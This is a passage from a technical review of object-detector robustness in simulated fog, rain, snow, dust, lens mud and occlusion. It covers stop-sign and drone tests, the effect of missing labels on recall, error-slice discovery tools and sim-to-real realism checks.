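|---|---|---|
| Ambulance in front, clear day | about 0 | 13.5 m |
| Ambulance, heavy rain at night | about 0 | 12.5 m |
| Ambulance, heavy rain by day | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
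| Ambulance, cloud, rain and fog at night | about 0 | 11–12 m |
| Tree in front, extreme rain, fog, low sun | 0.70 | 8 m |
| Altered sign, clear day | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Altered sign, sun glare | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Altered sign, thick fog, low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

All five models failed at the braking point when the parked ambulance obstructed the sign, even on a clear day. The ambulance stands still while the camera moves, so the fraction of the sign it hides changes during the approach. Vassilev and colleagues grade the obstruction as low, moderate or high but do not report the hidden fraction at each distance. It is therefore unclear whether the models failed to recognise a half-visible sign or whether almost none of the sign was visible until the car was 14 metres away.

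Confidence usually rose as the car got closer, but not steadily. On the rainy night it reached 0.68 at 16.55 metres and dropped to 0.55 three metres later. With the tree in front, it passed 0.75 at 19.55 metres and then fell well below that. Software that starts braking when confidence passes 0.75 might release the brakes when confidence drops.

Two details weaken the weather results. The limit stays at 25.55 metres in the rain, although the same formula gives 50.7 metres for wet asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.25. A wet-road scene could therefore pass even if the models recognised the sign too late for a comfortable stop. The glare scene also places the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, where a real sun could not shine into the lens.

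The researchers also drove a real car towards a stop sign with a person standing in front of it. At 10 mph, mean confidence fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was 10 metres away, and recovered by about 7 metres. At 25 mph, confidence stayed near zero until the car was inside its stopping distance of 19 metres. The drives reproduced the sudden drops and late detections found in simulation, but two drives can't separate the effect of speed from the effect of where the person stood.

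### Do combined conditions do more harm than their sum?

Vassilev and colleagues describe a compounding effect when several conditions occur together. Their examples show worse results in some combinations, but not that the combined loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses.

With the ambulance alone, the models reached the required confidence about 12 metres too late. Adding cloud, rain, fog and darkness delayed them by roughly another 2 metres, or 0.15 seconds at that speed. Mean confidence at the braking point was already near zero, so the weather could not lower it much further. For the altered sign, glare did not change mean confidence at the braking point, while fog and a low sun cut it from 0.40 to 0.02. There is no matching result for an ordinary sign in the same fog and light, so it is unclear how much of that fall the weather alone would have caused.

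Comparing the combined effect of fog and occlusion with their separate effects requires four measurements: with neither condition, with each alone, and with both. Suppose recall is 0.90 with neither, 0.70 with fog, 0.60 with occlusion, and 0.45 with both. Fog alone lowers recall by 0.20 and occlusion alone lowers it by 0.30. Together they lower it by 0.45, slightly less than the sum of 0.50.

But losses do not necessarily add. Fog left 78 percent of the original recall and the obstruction left 67 percent. If each condition removes the same share of the remaining recall as it does alone, the expected recall with both is 0.90 × 0.78 × 0.67, or about 0.47. The measured 0.45 is slightly worse. The combined harm is therefore less than expected if losses are added and more than expected if the remaining shares are multiplied, so a tester should choose the rule before looking at the results.

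In the edited KITTI photographs of Li and colleagues, YOLO11s met its required score in fog or low light alone but could fail with both. Such a failure doesn't show that the two conditions worsen each other's effects, because two losses that are tolerable separately can add up to cross a safety limit.

The 972 stop-sign scenes include every combination of their settings, so Vassilev and colleagues could make the four-way comparison without rendering new scenes. Until someone does, it will remain unclear whether fog, low sun and obstruction together do more harm than their separate effects would predict.

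### Drones in snow, fog and rain

Tests with a stop sign in one place give little evidence of how well models detect small moving targets. Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Clear Skies*, rendered drones flying over three urban settings. They took 15 flights from an existing set of clear-weather scenes and rendered them again with rain, fog, snow, falling leaves, and rain with fog. They also changed the trees and light to suit the season. The drone and camera positions stay the same, so each of the 55,187 new images matches a scene from the original flights.

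For YOLO models that had not trained on this weather, snow raised the share of missed drones by 15.8 percentage points and fog raised it by 12.7. The false discovery rate, the share of reported boxes that are wrong, hardly changed in either condition. Rain did less damage. Falling leaves had almost no effect on average precision but increased the false discovery rate, presumably because some leaves looked like drones.

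When a detector finds fewer objects but its false discovery rate stays the same, it also raises fewer false alarms. If it finds 80 of 100 drones and raises four false alarms, its false discovery rate is 4.8 percent. If it finds only 64 in snow, the same rate corresponds to about three false alarms, so the operator sees fewer alerts overall.

In snow, average precision at a lenient IoU cut-off of 0.25 fell by 8.1 points, about half the increase in misses. Lenhard and colleagues conclude that the weather pushes drones below the detection threshold. If so, a lower threshold would recover some of them. Average precision over the stricter cut-offs fell more, by 12.2 points, so snow also made the boxes less accurate.

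These scenes do not resolve the question of combined effects either. The rain-with-fog images use a fog setting of 0.2, while the fog-only images include settings up to 1.0, so comparing the two sets directly would mix the effects of adding rain and thinning the fog.

Lenhard and colleagues also used the new images to train detectors, which they tested on real photographs. On LRDDv1, a collection of photographs of distant drones, mAP@50 rose by an average of 12.7 points across seven YOLO models, but the share of missed drones barely changed. On DUT Anti-UAV, a more varied collection, the share of missed drones fell by an average of 4.4 points, but the false discovery rate rose in six of the seven models, from an average of 2.6 to 4.6 percent. The abstract describes a reduction in both misses and false alarms, which does not hold for DUT Anti-UAV.

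It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the weather. When Lenhard and colleagues replaced ordinary rendered images with weather images and kept the total number of images the same, a detector designed for drones showed no consistent gain on the public collections but did improve on their own recordings from fixed cameras. The real test images contain little visible rain, snow or fog, so the experiment can't show whether the training helps in bad weather.

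Target size remained a bigger problem than weather on LRDDv2, another collection of distant drones. Even after the extra training, the same detector missed 74 percent of the smallest drones and 3 percent of the large ones. Cutting each image into overlapping tiles, which preserves detail, reduced misses among the smallest drones to 43 percent, but the overall false discovery rate rose from 24 to 43 percent.

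### Vehicle recall in graded fog

FogDrive defines its fog levels more precisely, by visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. It uses the same equation as filters that add fog to photographs, but with exact distances from CARLA. Panwar and colleagues fine-tuned YOLOv8 on clear rendered images and tested it at each fog level. They also dehazed the foggy images with the dark channel prior, a method that needs no training, and separately trained one detector for each level. The table gives recall for vehicles.

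| Visibility | Trained on clear images | Same detector, dehazed images | Trained on that fog level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.623 | – | – |
| 165 m | 0.558 | 0.606 | 0.638 |
| 100 m | 0.440 | 0.555 | 0.673 |
| 50 m | 0.253 | 0.435 | 0.591 |

For the detector trained on clear images, the relative recall drop is 10, 29 and 59 percent. These figures probably understate the loss a little, because the standard YOLO evaluation program reports recall at the confidence threshold that gives the best F1 on the test images, so the threshold changes with the fog. If the threshold were set in clear air and kept fixed, as in AegisBench, recall would probably fall further.

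Dehazing helped most in thick fog, but training on foggy images helped more than dehazing. A neural network fine-tuned on FogDrive's image pairs restored images more accurately than the dark channel prior, an older dehazing method, with a PSNR 10 to 13 decibels higher. In the thickest fog, however, recall was lower with the network, at 0.408, than with the dark channel prior. Panwar and colleagues suggest that detectors depend more on outlines and contrast, which the dark channel prior exaggerates, than on accurate colour and texture.

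Surprisingly, the detectors trained on the two lighter fog levels had higher recall in fog than the clear-trained detector had in clear air. Panwar and colleagues think that fog simplifies the task by fading the background while the labelled vehicles, all within 100 metres, remain visible. At 100 metres' visibility, some of the extra recall came with lower precision, 0.773 compared with 0.808. Each detector was also tested in exactly the fog it was trained on, and Panwar and colleagues do not report how these detectors perform in clear air. Half the scenes are at night, but the results combine day and night, so they do not show recall on foggy nights.

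### Vehicles missing from the labels

All these recall figures depend on which vehicles have labels. CARLA records the position of every moving vehicle, including those behind buildings. To exclude hidden ones, Panwar and colleagues label a vehicle only if it is within 100 metres and at least five simulated lidar points land on it. A distant car that is visible to the camera can still receive fewer than five points and go unlabelled.

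Panwar and colleagues checked the labels for 8,096 images against a separate CARLA output that marks every vehicle pixel in the camera's view without using the lidar. They counted a visible vehicle as labelled if a box covered at least half its pixels, and they estimated its distance from its size in the image.

| Distance | Visible vehicles with a label |
|---|---|
| Under 20 m | 99.9% |
| 20–40 m | 99.3% |
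| 40–70 m | 91.4% |
| 70–100 m | 72.0% |
| All | 87.8% |

The recall that Panwar and colleagues report is the percentage of visible vehicles that are labelled in the ground truth. Their audit used no object detector. At 70 to 100 metres, the ground truth omits 28 percent of visible vehicles. Overall recall also depends on the minimum vehicle size, rising from 79.2 percent with a minimum of 50 pixels to 98.0 percent with a minimum of 400.

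Missing labels distort a detector's measured recall because the evaluator never asks whether it found the unlabelled vehicles. If c is the share of vehicles with labels, and the detector's recall is R₁ on labelled vehicles and R₂ on unlabelled ones, then

true recall = cR₁ + (1 − c)R₂

Suppose 100 vehicles are visible at 70 to 100 metres and 72 of them are labelled. A detector finds 50 of the labelled vehicles and 5 of the others. Its true recall is 55 out of 100, or 0.55, but the evaluator calculates 50 out of 72, or 0.69. The evaluator also counts the five correct detections of unlabelled vehicles as false alarms, which lowers the measured precision. An evaluator who knew only the 0.69 and the share of missing labels could work out only that true recall was between 0.50 and 0.78. It is likely to be in the lower part of that range, because a vehicle hit by few lidar points is usually small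 or partly hidden, which makes it hard to detect in the image too.

Missing labels can make fog look less harmful even if the detector finds labelled and unlabelled vehicles equally well at any given distance. For example, suppose a test set contains 100 near vehicles, all labelled, and 100 distant ones, 72 of them labelled. The detector finds 90 percent of the near vehicles in any weather, and half the distant ones in clear air but none in fog. True recall falls from 0.70 to 0.45, a relative drop of 36 percent. Recall on the labelled vehicles alone falls from 0.73 to 0.52, a drop of 29 percent, because the unlabelled vehicles are all distant, and those are the ones the detector loses in fog.

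In FogDrive, about 5 percent of the audited boxes contain almost no vehicle pixels, mostly because a wall or fence hid the vehicle from the camera but not from the lidar. No camera-based detector could find these vehicles, so they lower recall by the same proportion in clear air and fog and don't change the relative drop from clear air to fog.

CARLA treats parked cars as scenery and doesn't label them, so Panwar and colleagues removed them from every scene. This kept correct detections of parked cars from being counted as false alarms, but it also removed one of the most common obstructions on real streets.

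### Dust storms and muddy lenses

So far, we have learned more about lidar than about cameras from simulated dust storms. In *Analysis of Automotive Lidar Corner Cases Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, Alavi, Illing and colleagues (2025) placed a black or a white car 23 metres from a simulated lidar in CARLA and counted the laser points that came back from the car. The count began to fall at longer visibilities in dust than in fog, which they had expected because mineral grains scatter less of the light forward than water droplets do. The black car, which reflects about 4 percent of the laser light compared with 80 percent for the white one, also disappeared sooner than the white car. In fog, the black car returned no points once visibility fell below 140 metres.

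These results do not apply to object detectors that use camera images. Lidar light crosses the dust or fog twice, while light from an object to a camera crosses it once. In fog with 100 metres' visibility, half the light from a car 23 metres away reaches a camera, but only a quarter of a laser pulse remains after the round trip. A black car also reflects little laser light, but in a photograph it may stand out better than a white car against pale dust.

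*Performance Degradation of Object Detection Neural Networks Under Natural Visual Contamination* (2026) tests how mud on a camera lens affects RT-DETR and five families of YOLO models. Researchers at Széchenyi István University in Hungary used the aiSim driving simulator to render six urban and suburban traffic scenes, each with a clean lens and with ten increasing amounts of mud. Mud reduced detection performance in every model. The smallest versions were affected most, and large versions withstood mud little better than medium ones.

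The position of the mud mattered as well as the amount, and mud near the centre of the image was especially harmful. One likely reason is that a forward-facing camera shows the distant road near the centre, where vehicles and people are small enough for a single patch to cover. The same patch in a corner might hide only sky or part of a nearby building. The percentage of the lens covered therefore does not fully describe a test. With only six scenes, the results also depend heavily on where the vehicles and pedestrians happened to be.

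### How much of an object must stay visible

None of these rendered tests reports how recall changes with the fraction of each object that is hidden, although a simulator can measure both. The closest available results come from related tasks.

*Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) tests a model that estimates which way an object is facing. The researchers covered part of each object's box in ordinary photographs with a black rectangle, which they enlarged in steps. The model was right to within 30 degrees for 79.8 percent of unobstructed objects, 74.8 percent with about 40 percent of the box covered, and 70.8 percent with half covered. Accuracy then fell to 44.0 percent at 70 percent coverage and 20.4 percent at 80 percent. These figures measure accuracy in judging direction rather than recall, and a detector could still find a car without knowing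 which way it faces. But if recall follows a similar curve, a single "partly occluded" category would combine objects that are almost as easy to detect as unobstructed ones with others that are nearly impossible to detect.

The kind of obstruction seems to matter too. The same model was right 63.0 percent of the time on a separate set of images with 60 to 80 percent occlusion, compared with 44.0 percent when a black rectangle covered 70 percent of the box. The two tests may define coverage differently, so the gap is only suggestive.

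*Enhancing annotations for 5D apple pose estimation through 3D Gaussian Splatting (3DGS)* (2025) is closer to the task of detection. It compares real photographs of apples in orchards with images rendered from a three-dimensional reconstruction of the same kind of scene, and reports F1 for test sets that include increasingly hidden apples. Including heavily hidden apples reduced F1 less in the rendered images than in the photographs. A rendered test of pedestrians might likewise underestimate the harm from occlusion, though apples hidden by leaves are very different from people hidden by vans.

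Tests with pedestrians also need to record what causes the occlusion. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* separates people hidden by their surroundings, people hidden by other pedestrians, and people hidden by both. In a crowd, the boxes of neighbouring people overlap so much that it can be unclear whether the detector missed someone.

The CARLA experiment in *Occlusion for Free* used perfect boxes from the simulator instead of a detector's output, so it did not measure recall. Its paired frames would be a suitable starting point for measuring recall directly. A tester could run a detector on them, but would need to sort the pedestrians by distance as well as hidden fraction, because someone half hidden at 10 metres still shows eight times as many pixels as someone in full view at 40 metres.

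## How failures group across conditions, objects and models

A detector with a recall of 0.60 in both fog and dust may miss the same pedestrians in both conditions or mostly different ones, and a second detector with the same recall may miss others. Recall figures alone can show which conditions reduce recall by similar amounts. To learn which objects a detector tends to miss in the same conditions, or which misses two detectors share, a tester needs a record of whether each detector found each object in each condition.

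### Conditions that do similar damage

Vinaykumar and Kamasani sort the nine corruptions in AegisBench by the disaster that produces them. The table below instead orders them by relative recall drop on SARD at severity 3, calculated from the published recalls.

| Condition | Disaster family | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR | YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low light | Storm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dust | Earthquake | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
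| Muddy water | Flood | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Firelit haze | Wildfire | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Smoke | Wildfire | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Motion blur | Storm | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Standing flood water | Flood | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Sun glare | Flood | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Rain | Storm | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Corruptions from the same disaster often affect detectors very differently, as rain and low light do in the storm family. Dust and muddy water cause almost the same drops in performance, differing by 0.07 on average across the three detectors. Smoke and motion blur are equally close, but smoke differs from firelit haze, the other wildfire condition, by 0.22.

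When losses are averaged over all three severities, flood is the mildest family for every detector on both image collections, at 23 to 30 percent. But a crew that relied on this average would be badly prepared for muddy water, where detectors lose 79 to 92 percent of their recall on SARD at severity 3.

Firelit haze falls into different groups for different models. For RT-DETR and YOLOv11 it is nearly as harmful as dust, while for Faster R-CNN it is about as harmful as motion blur. In smoke, Faster R-CNN does worst of the three. The same reversal appears on HERIDAL, where Faster R-CNN loses 46 percent of its recall in firelit haze and 80 percent in smoke, while RT-DETR loses 89 and 60 percent and YOLOv11 loses 81 and 47 percent. Because the pattern recurs in two separate collections, it is unlikely to be an accident of the test images.

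The groups also depend on how strong each corruption is. Thinner dust, for example, might do about as much damage as smoke. On HERIDAL, where the simulated rain streaks are much longer, rain reduces recall by at least 93 percent, which puts it in the same group as low light. Similar losses can have different causes. Smoke reduces contrast and motion blur smears outlines, so training a detector on one would not necessarily help with the other.

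### Objects lost together

Suppose a detector finds all 1,000 objects in a set of clear images. Fog hides 300 of them from the detector and dust hides 400. (These figures are invented.) If the two sets of misses were independent, dust would hide 40 percent of the objects lost in fog, just as it hides 40 percent of all objects. The expected number lost in both conditions is

1,000 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 120

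If the detector loses 250 objects in both fog and dust, the two conditions expose a shared weakness. Those 250 are 83 percent of the objects it loses in fog. If the losses were independent, the detector would lose about 120 objects in both conditions, with a standard deviation of about 7, so chance alone would rarely produce an overlap this large.

Equal recall does not show how many missed objects two conditions have in common. If the model also missed 300 objects in dust, the two conditions could share anywhere from none to all 300 of their misses.

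The calculation should include only objects that the detector finds in clear air. YOLOv11 misses 11 percent of the people in the clear SARD images, and it will probably miss most of those same people in fog and dust too. Including them would create an overlap between fog and dust failures that has nothing to do with the weather.

Very severe conditions are also uninformative. At severity 3, YOLOv11 misses about 1,033 of the 1,097 people on SARD in dust and 988 in firelit haze, so it must miss at least 924 people in both. If the misses were independent, it would miss about 930 in both. The largest possible overlap is 988, so even a complete overlap would be close to the number expected by chance. Milder severities leave more room for the two sets of misses to differ.

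### Searching for error slices

A large overlap suggests that the lost objects have something in common, but doesn't show what it is. They might be small, partly hidden or dressed in dark colours. An error slice is a describable group of cases on which a model does unusually badly. Testers can look for slices by eye, but a detector may make thousands of errors, so several programs now do the first sorting automatically.

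*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) begins by making two crops for every miss, false alarm and correct detection, one of the object and one of a region around it twice as large. A neural network called BLIP-2 converts each crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for images that look alike. VISLIX then joins the two embeddings so that the result describes both the object and its surroundings.

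Next, UMAP reduces the embedding of each miss or false alarm to ten numbers, in a way meant to keep similar cases close together. HDBSCAN, a clustering method, then sorts the errors into dense groups, each a candidate slice, and leaves out isolated errors. To estimate a slice's precision and recall, VISLIX adds every correct detection whose distance from an error in the group is less than the typical distance between those errors and their nearest neighbours. Finally, language models examine the crops, answer questions about weather, lighting and obstructions, and write a description of the slice.

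Yan and colleagues tried this on four Fast R-CNN detectors, each trained to find one kind of object in Pascal photographs. VISLIX formed 13 slices from the car detector's 186 false alarms and 209 misses, and 24 slices from the person detector's errors. One car slice came from airports, where the detector mistook trucks and aircraft for cars and missed cars behind luggage carts. An expert who examined this slice noticed that some of its supposed false alarms were real cars that the annotators had not labelled. HDBSCAN also left out a group of the person detector's errors involving people and horses, although the group was dense enough for an expert to see.

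Experts can also create a slice by typing a description. One expert searched for cars in snow and selected five false alarms and eight misses. VISLIX gave a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27 for this selection, which imply only three correct detections (3/8 and 3/11). The 95 percent interval for that recall is about 0.06 to 0.61, still below the car detector's overall recall of 0.78.

However, the search covers only descriptions of errors. If VISLIX then adds correct detections by the same distance rule it uses for its other slices, a car that the detector found easily in snow counts only if it resembles one of the failures. The true recall in snow could therefore be much higher than 0.27.

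*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) avoids this problem by describing the images before looking at the errors. GPT proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, such as object visibility, background clutter and image sharpness. It then gives each image one tag per attribute. A slice is the set of images that share a combination of tags, such as "partly hidden", "high clutter" and "dark".

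With 30 attributes and four possible tags for each, there are about 260,000 three-tag slices (4,060 ways to choose three attributes, times 64 tag combinations for each choice). HiBug2 starts with single tags and discards any slice with fewer than ten images. Adding a tag can't make a slice larger, so if only eight images show a damaged car, the program can skip damaged cars at night. Skipping these slices made the search for three-tag slices about 115 times faster than checking every combination.

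HiBug2 can't rule out a slice that combines several tags just because a detector does well on each tag alone. The detector may cope with darkness and with clutter but fail when both are present. After listing the combinations, HiBug2 removes any slice on which the model does better than on the larger group the slice came from. It reports the remaining slices whose average score is at least 0.2 below the model's overall score. For detectors, the score is average IoU, which falls when a detector misses objects or places boxes badly.

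On cars and pedestrians in KITTI, this produced between 2,014 slices (for the detector CO-DINO) and 4,808 (for YOLOv8). These are too many to investigate separately, and many of them contain the same objects. But some of the patterns extended beyond the original images. When Chen and colleagues replaced one tag in a known slice with a similar tag, YOLOv8's average performance on the new slices was 64.6 percent below its overall level, compared with 18.0 percent below on slices that GPT suggested without seeing the detector's errors.

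Tags describe relationships poorly. For example, "bicycle" and "partly hidden" do not specify whether a rider or a parked car hides the bicycle. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses whole phrases instead, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A language model generates candidate phrases from a task description and captions of sample images. A vision-language model then judges whether each phrase applies to each object. The score is the probability it assigns to "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

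If the hypothesis describes a real weakness, the detector should fail more often on objects with higher scores. Zhang and colleagues take the objects that score above 0.5, sort them by score and slide a window along the list. In each window they fit a line relating the detector's errors to the score, and they keep the hypothesis if the steepest slope is above 0.2. This test is lenient, because a window may contain as few as five objects and some lines will slope upwards by chance. A stricter version, which requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with a p-value below 0.05, gave an overall F1 of 0.78 instead of 0.77. The results remained stable after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

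A hypothesis that fails the test is not necessarily wrong. For example, there were too few cars heavily hidden by trees to reach a conclusion. The program also rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend, although distance is among the best-known reasons for misses. The scores may have been too similar among distant cars to reveal a trend.

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark to compare such programs, using more than 12,000 images of street scenes, faces and everyday objects. Three researchers examined the errors of four detectors and defined 21 slices, and annotators marked the objects that belonged to each. On average, 73 percent of the ten objects GH-ESD ranked highest for a slice belonged to it, compared with 63 percent for HiBug2. GH-ESD grouped misses better (79 percent) than false alarms (64 percent).

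GH-ESD also produced a much shorter list than HiBug2. It reported 102 slices, of which 74 percent matched one of the researchers' descriptions, and together they covered 90 percent of those descriptions. HiBug2 reported 3,666 slices, of which 36 percent matched, and they covered 71 percent of the descriptions. The comparison probably favours GH-ESD, because the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote its hypotheses and judged whether the descriptions matched. The benchmark is also simpler than real test results, because Zhang and colleagues replaced every error outside the chosen slices with the correct answer, so neither program had to separate the slices from unrelated mistakes.

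### From a cluster to a cause

Clusters depend on what the embedding records. BLIP-2's embeddings were not trained to explain a car detector's errors, and crops of a distant car and a near one can look alike once resized. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that small objects can produce inconsistent slices. They also found descriptions that attributed the dog detector's errors to towels and pillows, when the more likely cause was that these objects hid part of the dog. Fog changes the appearance of every crop, so misses in foggy images may cluster together even if the detector would have missed the same objects in clear air.

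*CB-SLICE* (2026), which groups errors by recognisable concepts, found that the number of groups strongly affects their quality, although researchers often choose that number by rule of thumb. One large group might combine people hidden by fog with people hidden by vans, while dividing the same errors into 50 groups might leave only a few cases in each.

Small groups often have low recall by chance. If a detector misses 20 percent of all objects and a tester picks groups of ten at random, about 12 percent of the groups will contain four or more misses, which puts their recall at least 0.2 below average. Among 10,000 such groups, about 1,200 would look like error slices although nothing connects the objects in them. With 100 objects in each group, chance would almost never produce so large a drop. HiBug2 accepts slices of ten images and searches a very large number of combinations, so some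 of the thousands of slices it reports are probably accidental. A tester can guard against this by finding slices in one half of the images and measuring their recall on the other half.

People also misread slices. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 people 40 slices of images on which a model trained on COCO had failed, and asked them to describe where the model did badly. The researchers then checked the descriptions on other matching images. Participants' descriptions were correct more often for slices from two clustering programs than for a random selection of errors. But the number of images that fitted a description did not predict whether it was correct, and people often described the same slice differently.

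A slice made up only of failures can't show whether a condition makes a detector do worse. For example, 18 of 20 missed stop signs may be in snow, but if 90 percent of all the stop signs in the collection are in snow, the detector may do just as well there as anywhere else.

A real difference in recall may still have another cause. In the invented example, 250 objects disappeared in both fog and dust when independence predicted 120. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 objects are far away. Fog hides 280 of these and dust hides 340, while among the 600 nearer objects fog hides 20 and dust hides 60. If the misses are independent within each distance group, the expected overlap is

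280 × 340 / 400 + 20 × 60 / 600 = 238 + 2 = 240

Distance therefore explains nearly all of the excess. The shared weakness is a real difficulty with distant objects, and researchers looking for a special similarity between fog and dust would probably find little.

Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, use matching to separate such causes. Let X and Y be two groups of pedestrians and P the model's score on each one. The ordinary difference between the groups is

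Δ = mean of P over X − mean of P over Y

The matched difference is the average of P(x) − P(y) over pairs of similar pedestrians, one from each group. Each pedestrian in the smaller group is paired with the most similar one in the other group, based on properties such as distance, size and visible fraction, and pairs that are too dissimilar are left out. If Δ is large but the matched difference is close to zero, the property that defines the groups is probably not the cause of the large Δ.

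They applied this method to 24,424 pedestrians in CARLA images and a model that labels each pixel, a task related to detection. The model did worse on some of the simulator's pedestrian figures than on others, but the figure itself was the reason in only some cases. In the others, the figures differed in some other way, such as distance. Fog tests could use the same method to compare, for example, people in dark and light clothing at equal distances. But it can match only on recorded properties, and if every dark-clothed person is far away, there will be no suitable pairs.

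### Changing one thing at a time

A more direct check is to make new images that change only the suspected cause. Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023), in *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, do this for single cars. SCROD cuts a car out of a photograph, then uses a series of image-generating networks to recolour it and turn it to a chosen angle. It then resizes and positions the car, and another network generates a scene around it from a written description. SCROD makes 16 images for each setting that differ only in random details, so an error that appears in all 16 is unlikely to come from one odd picture.

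Two of the examples involve fog. A detector called FCOS labelled a purple SUV on a foggy beach as a bus in all 16 images. When the researchers made the car a little over twice as large, FCOS recognised it in 13. It labelled a purple coupe on a foggy street as a suitcase in all 16 images, and turning the car ten degrees corrected every one. The fog was still present in the images FCOS got right, so fog alone does not explain either error, though a clustering program might well have grouped both under "fog".

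Fog may still contribute to the error. Boreiko and colleagues changed the size and the angle, but testing the effect of fog would require the same small SUV on the same beach in clear air. If FCOS recognised it there, the error would depend on both the fog and the car's small size.

SCROD shows only one car at a time, so it can't test scene occlusion. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (Boreiko, Hein and Metzen, 2024) introduced BEV2EGO for scenes with several cars. The tester places the cars on an overhead plan of the road. BEV2EGO calculates where and at what angle each would appear to a street-level camera, then generates the road and background. In one scene, YOLOv5n gave a partly hidden blue car a confidence of 32 percent, which fell to zero when another car covered slightly more of it. In another, Faster R-CNN labelled a partly hidden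 black sports car as a boat. Either exposing more of the car or changing its colour corrected the error.

The researchers generated 1,200 two-car scenes, with nine versions of each. A scene's failure score is 100 minus the detector's median percentage confidence, across the nine versions, that a correctly placed box contains a car.

In the BEV2EGO images, the failure score averaged over ten models and five types of car was 24.4 on snowy streets and 28.6 on highways. Only lakeside scenes scored lower than snowy streets, at 23.9. Snow on the ground therefore did not make cars especially hard to detect. The expert who found the snow slice in VISLIX blamed poor visibility and cars covered in snow or branches. The BEV2EGO images do not test these conditions, so "snow" is too broad a label for either result.

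Generated images may also cause errors of their own. To check, Boreiko and colleagues made 600 images with different amounts of occlusion by pasting photographs of real cars over one another. Results on these images and the generated ones had an average rank correlation of 0.91 for the first five models, but only 0.66 for all ten. The 600 images were also composites rather than unedited photographs, and none contained fog or dust.

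### Misses that detectors share

Chen and colleagues compared the tenth of HiBug2 slices on which each of four detectors (YOLOv8, CO-DINO, ViTDet-L and RTMDet-X) performed worst. These lists overlapped by 86 percent on average, whereas random lists would overlap by about 10 percent. The overlap for three image classifiers was 31 percent. Chen and colleagues suggest that detectors fail mainly because some objects are hard for any model to find, while classifiers depend more on the peculiarities of their training data.

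The detectors could have an 86 percent overlap between slices without missing 86 percent of the same objects, because each object belongs to many slices. With 20 attributes, an object belongs to 1,140 slices, one for every choice of three attributes. A few tiny cars that all four detectors miss could therefore put hundreds of the same slices on every list. The KITTI images also show ordinary driving conditions, and the detectors' failures may overlap less in bad weather. A test of this could keep the scenes fixed while varying the weather and light, as Li and colleagues did, and record which objects each detector missed.

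SCROD also found errors that were specific to one detector. In every image of a small side-on sedan against a plain blue background, YOLOv5n labelled the car as an aircraft or another wrong class. FCOS was wrong in 8 percent of these images, and three other detectors were always right. But the researchers chose this example because the detectors disagreed, so it does not show how common such errors are.

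In the two-car scenes from BEV2EGO, the usual ranking of the detectors changed.

| Detector | mAP on COCO, percent | Failure score, two-car scenes |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x6 | 54.1 | 31.5 |
| RT-DETR-l | 52.4 | 17.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.7 | 11.2 |
| YOLOv8n | 36.6 | 43.2 |
| YOLOv5n | 27.5 | 49.5 |

YOLOv5x6 has the highest mAP but a much worse failure score than Faster R-CNN. This may be partly because confidence scores are not comparable between models. If a YOLO model finds a car with a confidence of 0.60, the failure score is 40, even though the car would count as found at any threshold up to 0.60. It would be fairer to compare how many cars each detector found at its own threshold.

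Shared misses matter most when one detector is meant to back up another. In another invented example, two detectors each miss 300 of 1,000 objects. If their misses are independent, both miss only 90 objects, and the pair has a recall of 0.91. If they share 250 misses, the pair's recall is 0.75, only slightly better than the 0.70 of either detector alone.

The published AegisBench recall figures limit how many people such a pair could find. In severity 3 firelit haze on SARD, Faster R-CNN finds 40.7 percent of the people and YOLOv11 finds 9.9 percent. Together they would find at least 40.7 percent, if YOLOv11 finds nobody that Faster R-CNN misses, and at most 50.6 percent, if they never find the same person. In the darkest images both detectors find nobody, so pairing them would not help.

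## Comparisons with physical test chambers and real weather

If a detector's recall falls from 0.90 to 0.40 in simulated fog, it may fall by more or less on a foggy road. The difference between a model's behaviour on simulated and on real degraded images is the sim-to-real gap. Testers can judge a simulation by four standards:

- **Appearance:** the simulated images look like real ones.
- **Physical match:** measurable quantities, such as visibility or the size and speed of raindrops, agree with those in real weather.
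- **Response:** a detector loses about as much recall in the simulation as in the real condition.
- **Ranking:** the detectors that do best in the simulation also do best in the real condition.

The standard that matters depends on the decision. A team choosing between two detectors needs only the ranking to be right, while a harbour deciding at what visibility to stop relying on its cameras also needs the response to be right. Appearance and physical match matter mainly as evidence that the ranking and response are right, and they are fairly weak evidence.

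### Images that look real

Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, tested how realistic synthetic fog, rain, snow and night look. They added each condition to 40 clear-day photographs taken from cars, using two libraries of rule-based filters and four generative models that edit images from written instructions. The photographs came from ACDC, a collection of driving scenes that also includes real examples of all four conditions.

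Three vision-language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each compared the edited photographs with the originals. They accepted an edit only if the weather looked convincing and the rest of the scene had not changed. This gave 480 verdicts for each editing method. The models also judged 40 real images of each weather condition. The table gives the share of images accepted.

| Images | Fog | Night | All four conditions |
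|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Qwen Image Edit Plus (best generative editor) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Flux Kontext (worst generative editor) | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| imgaug (better filter library) | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
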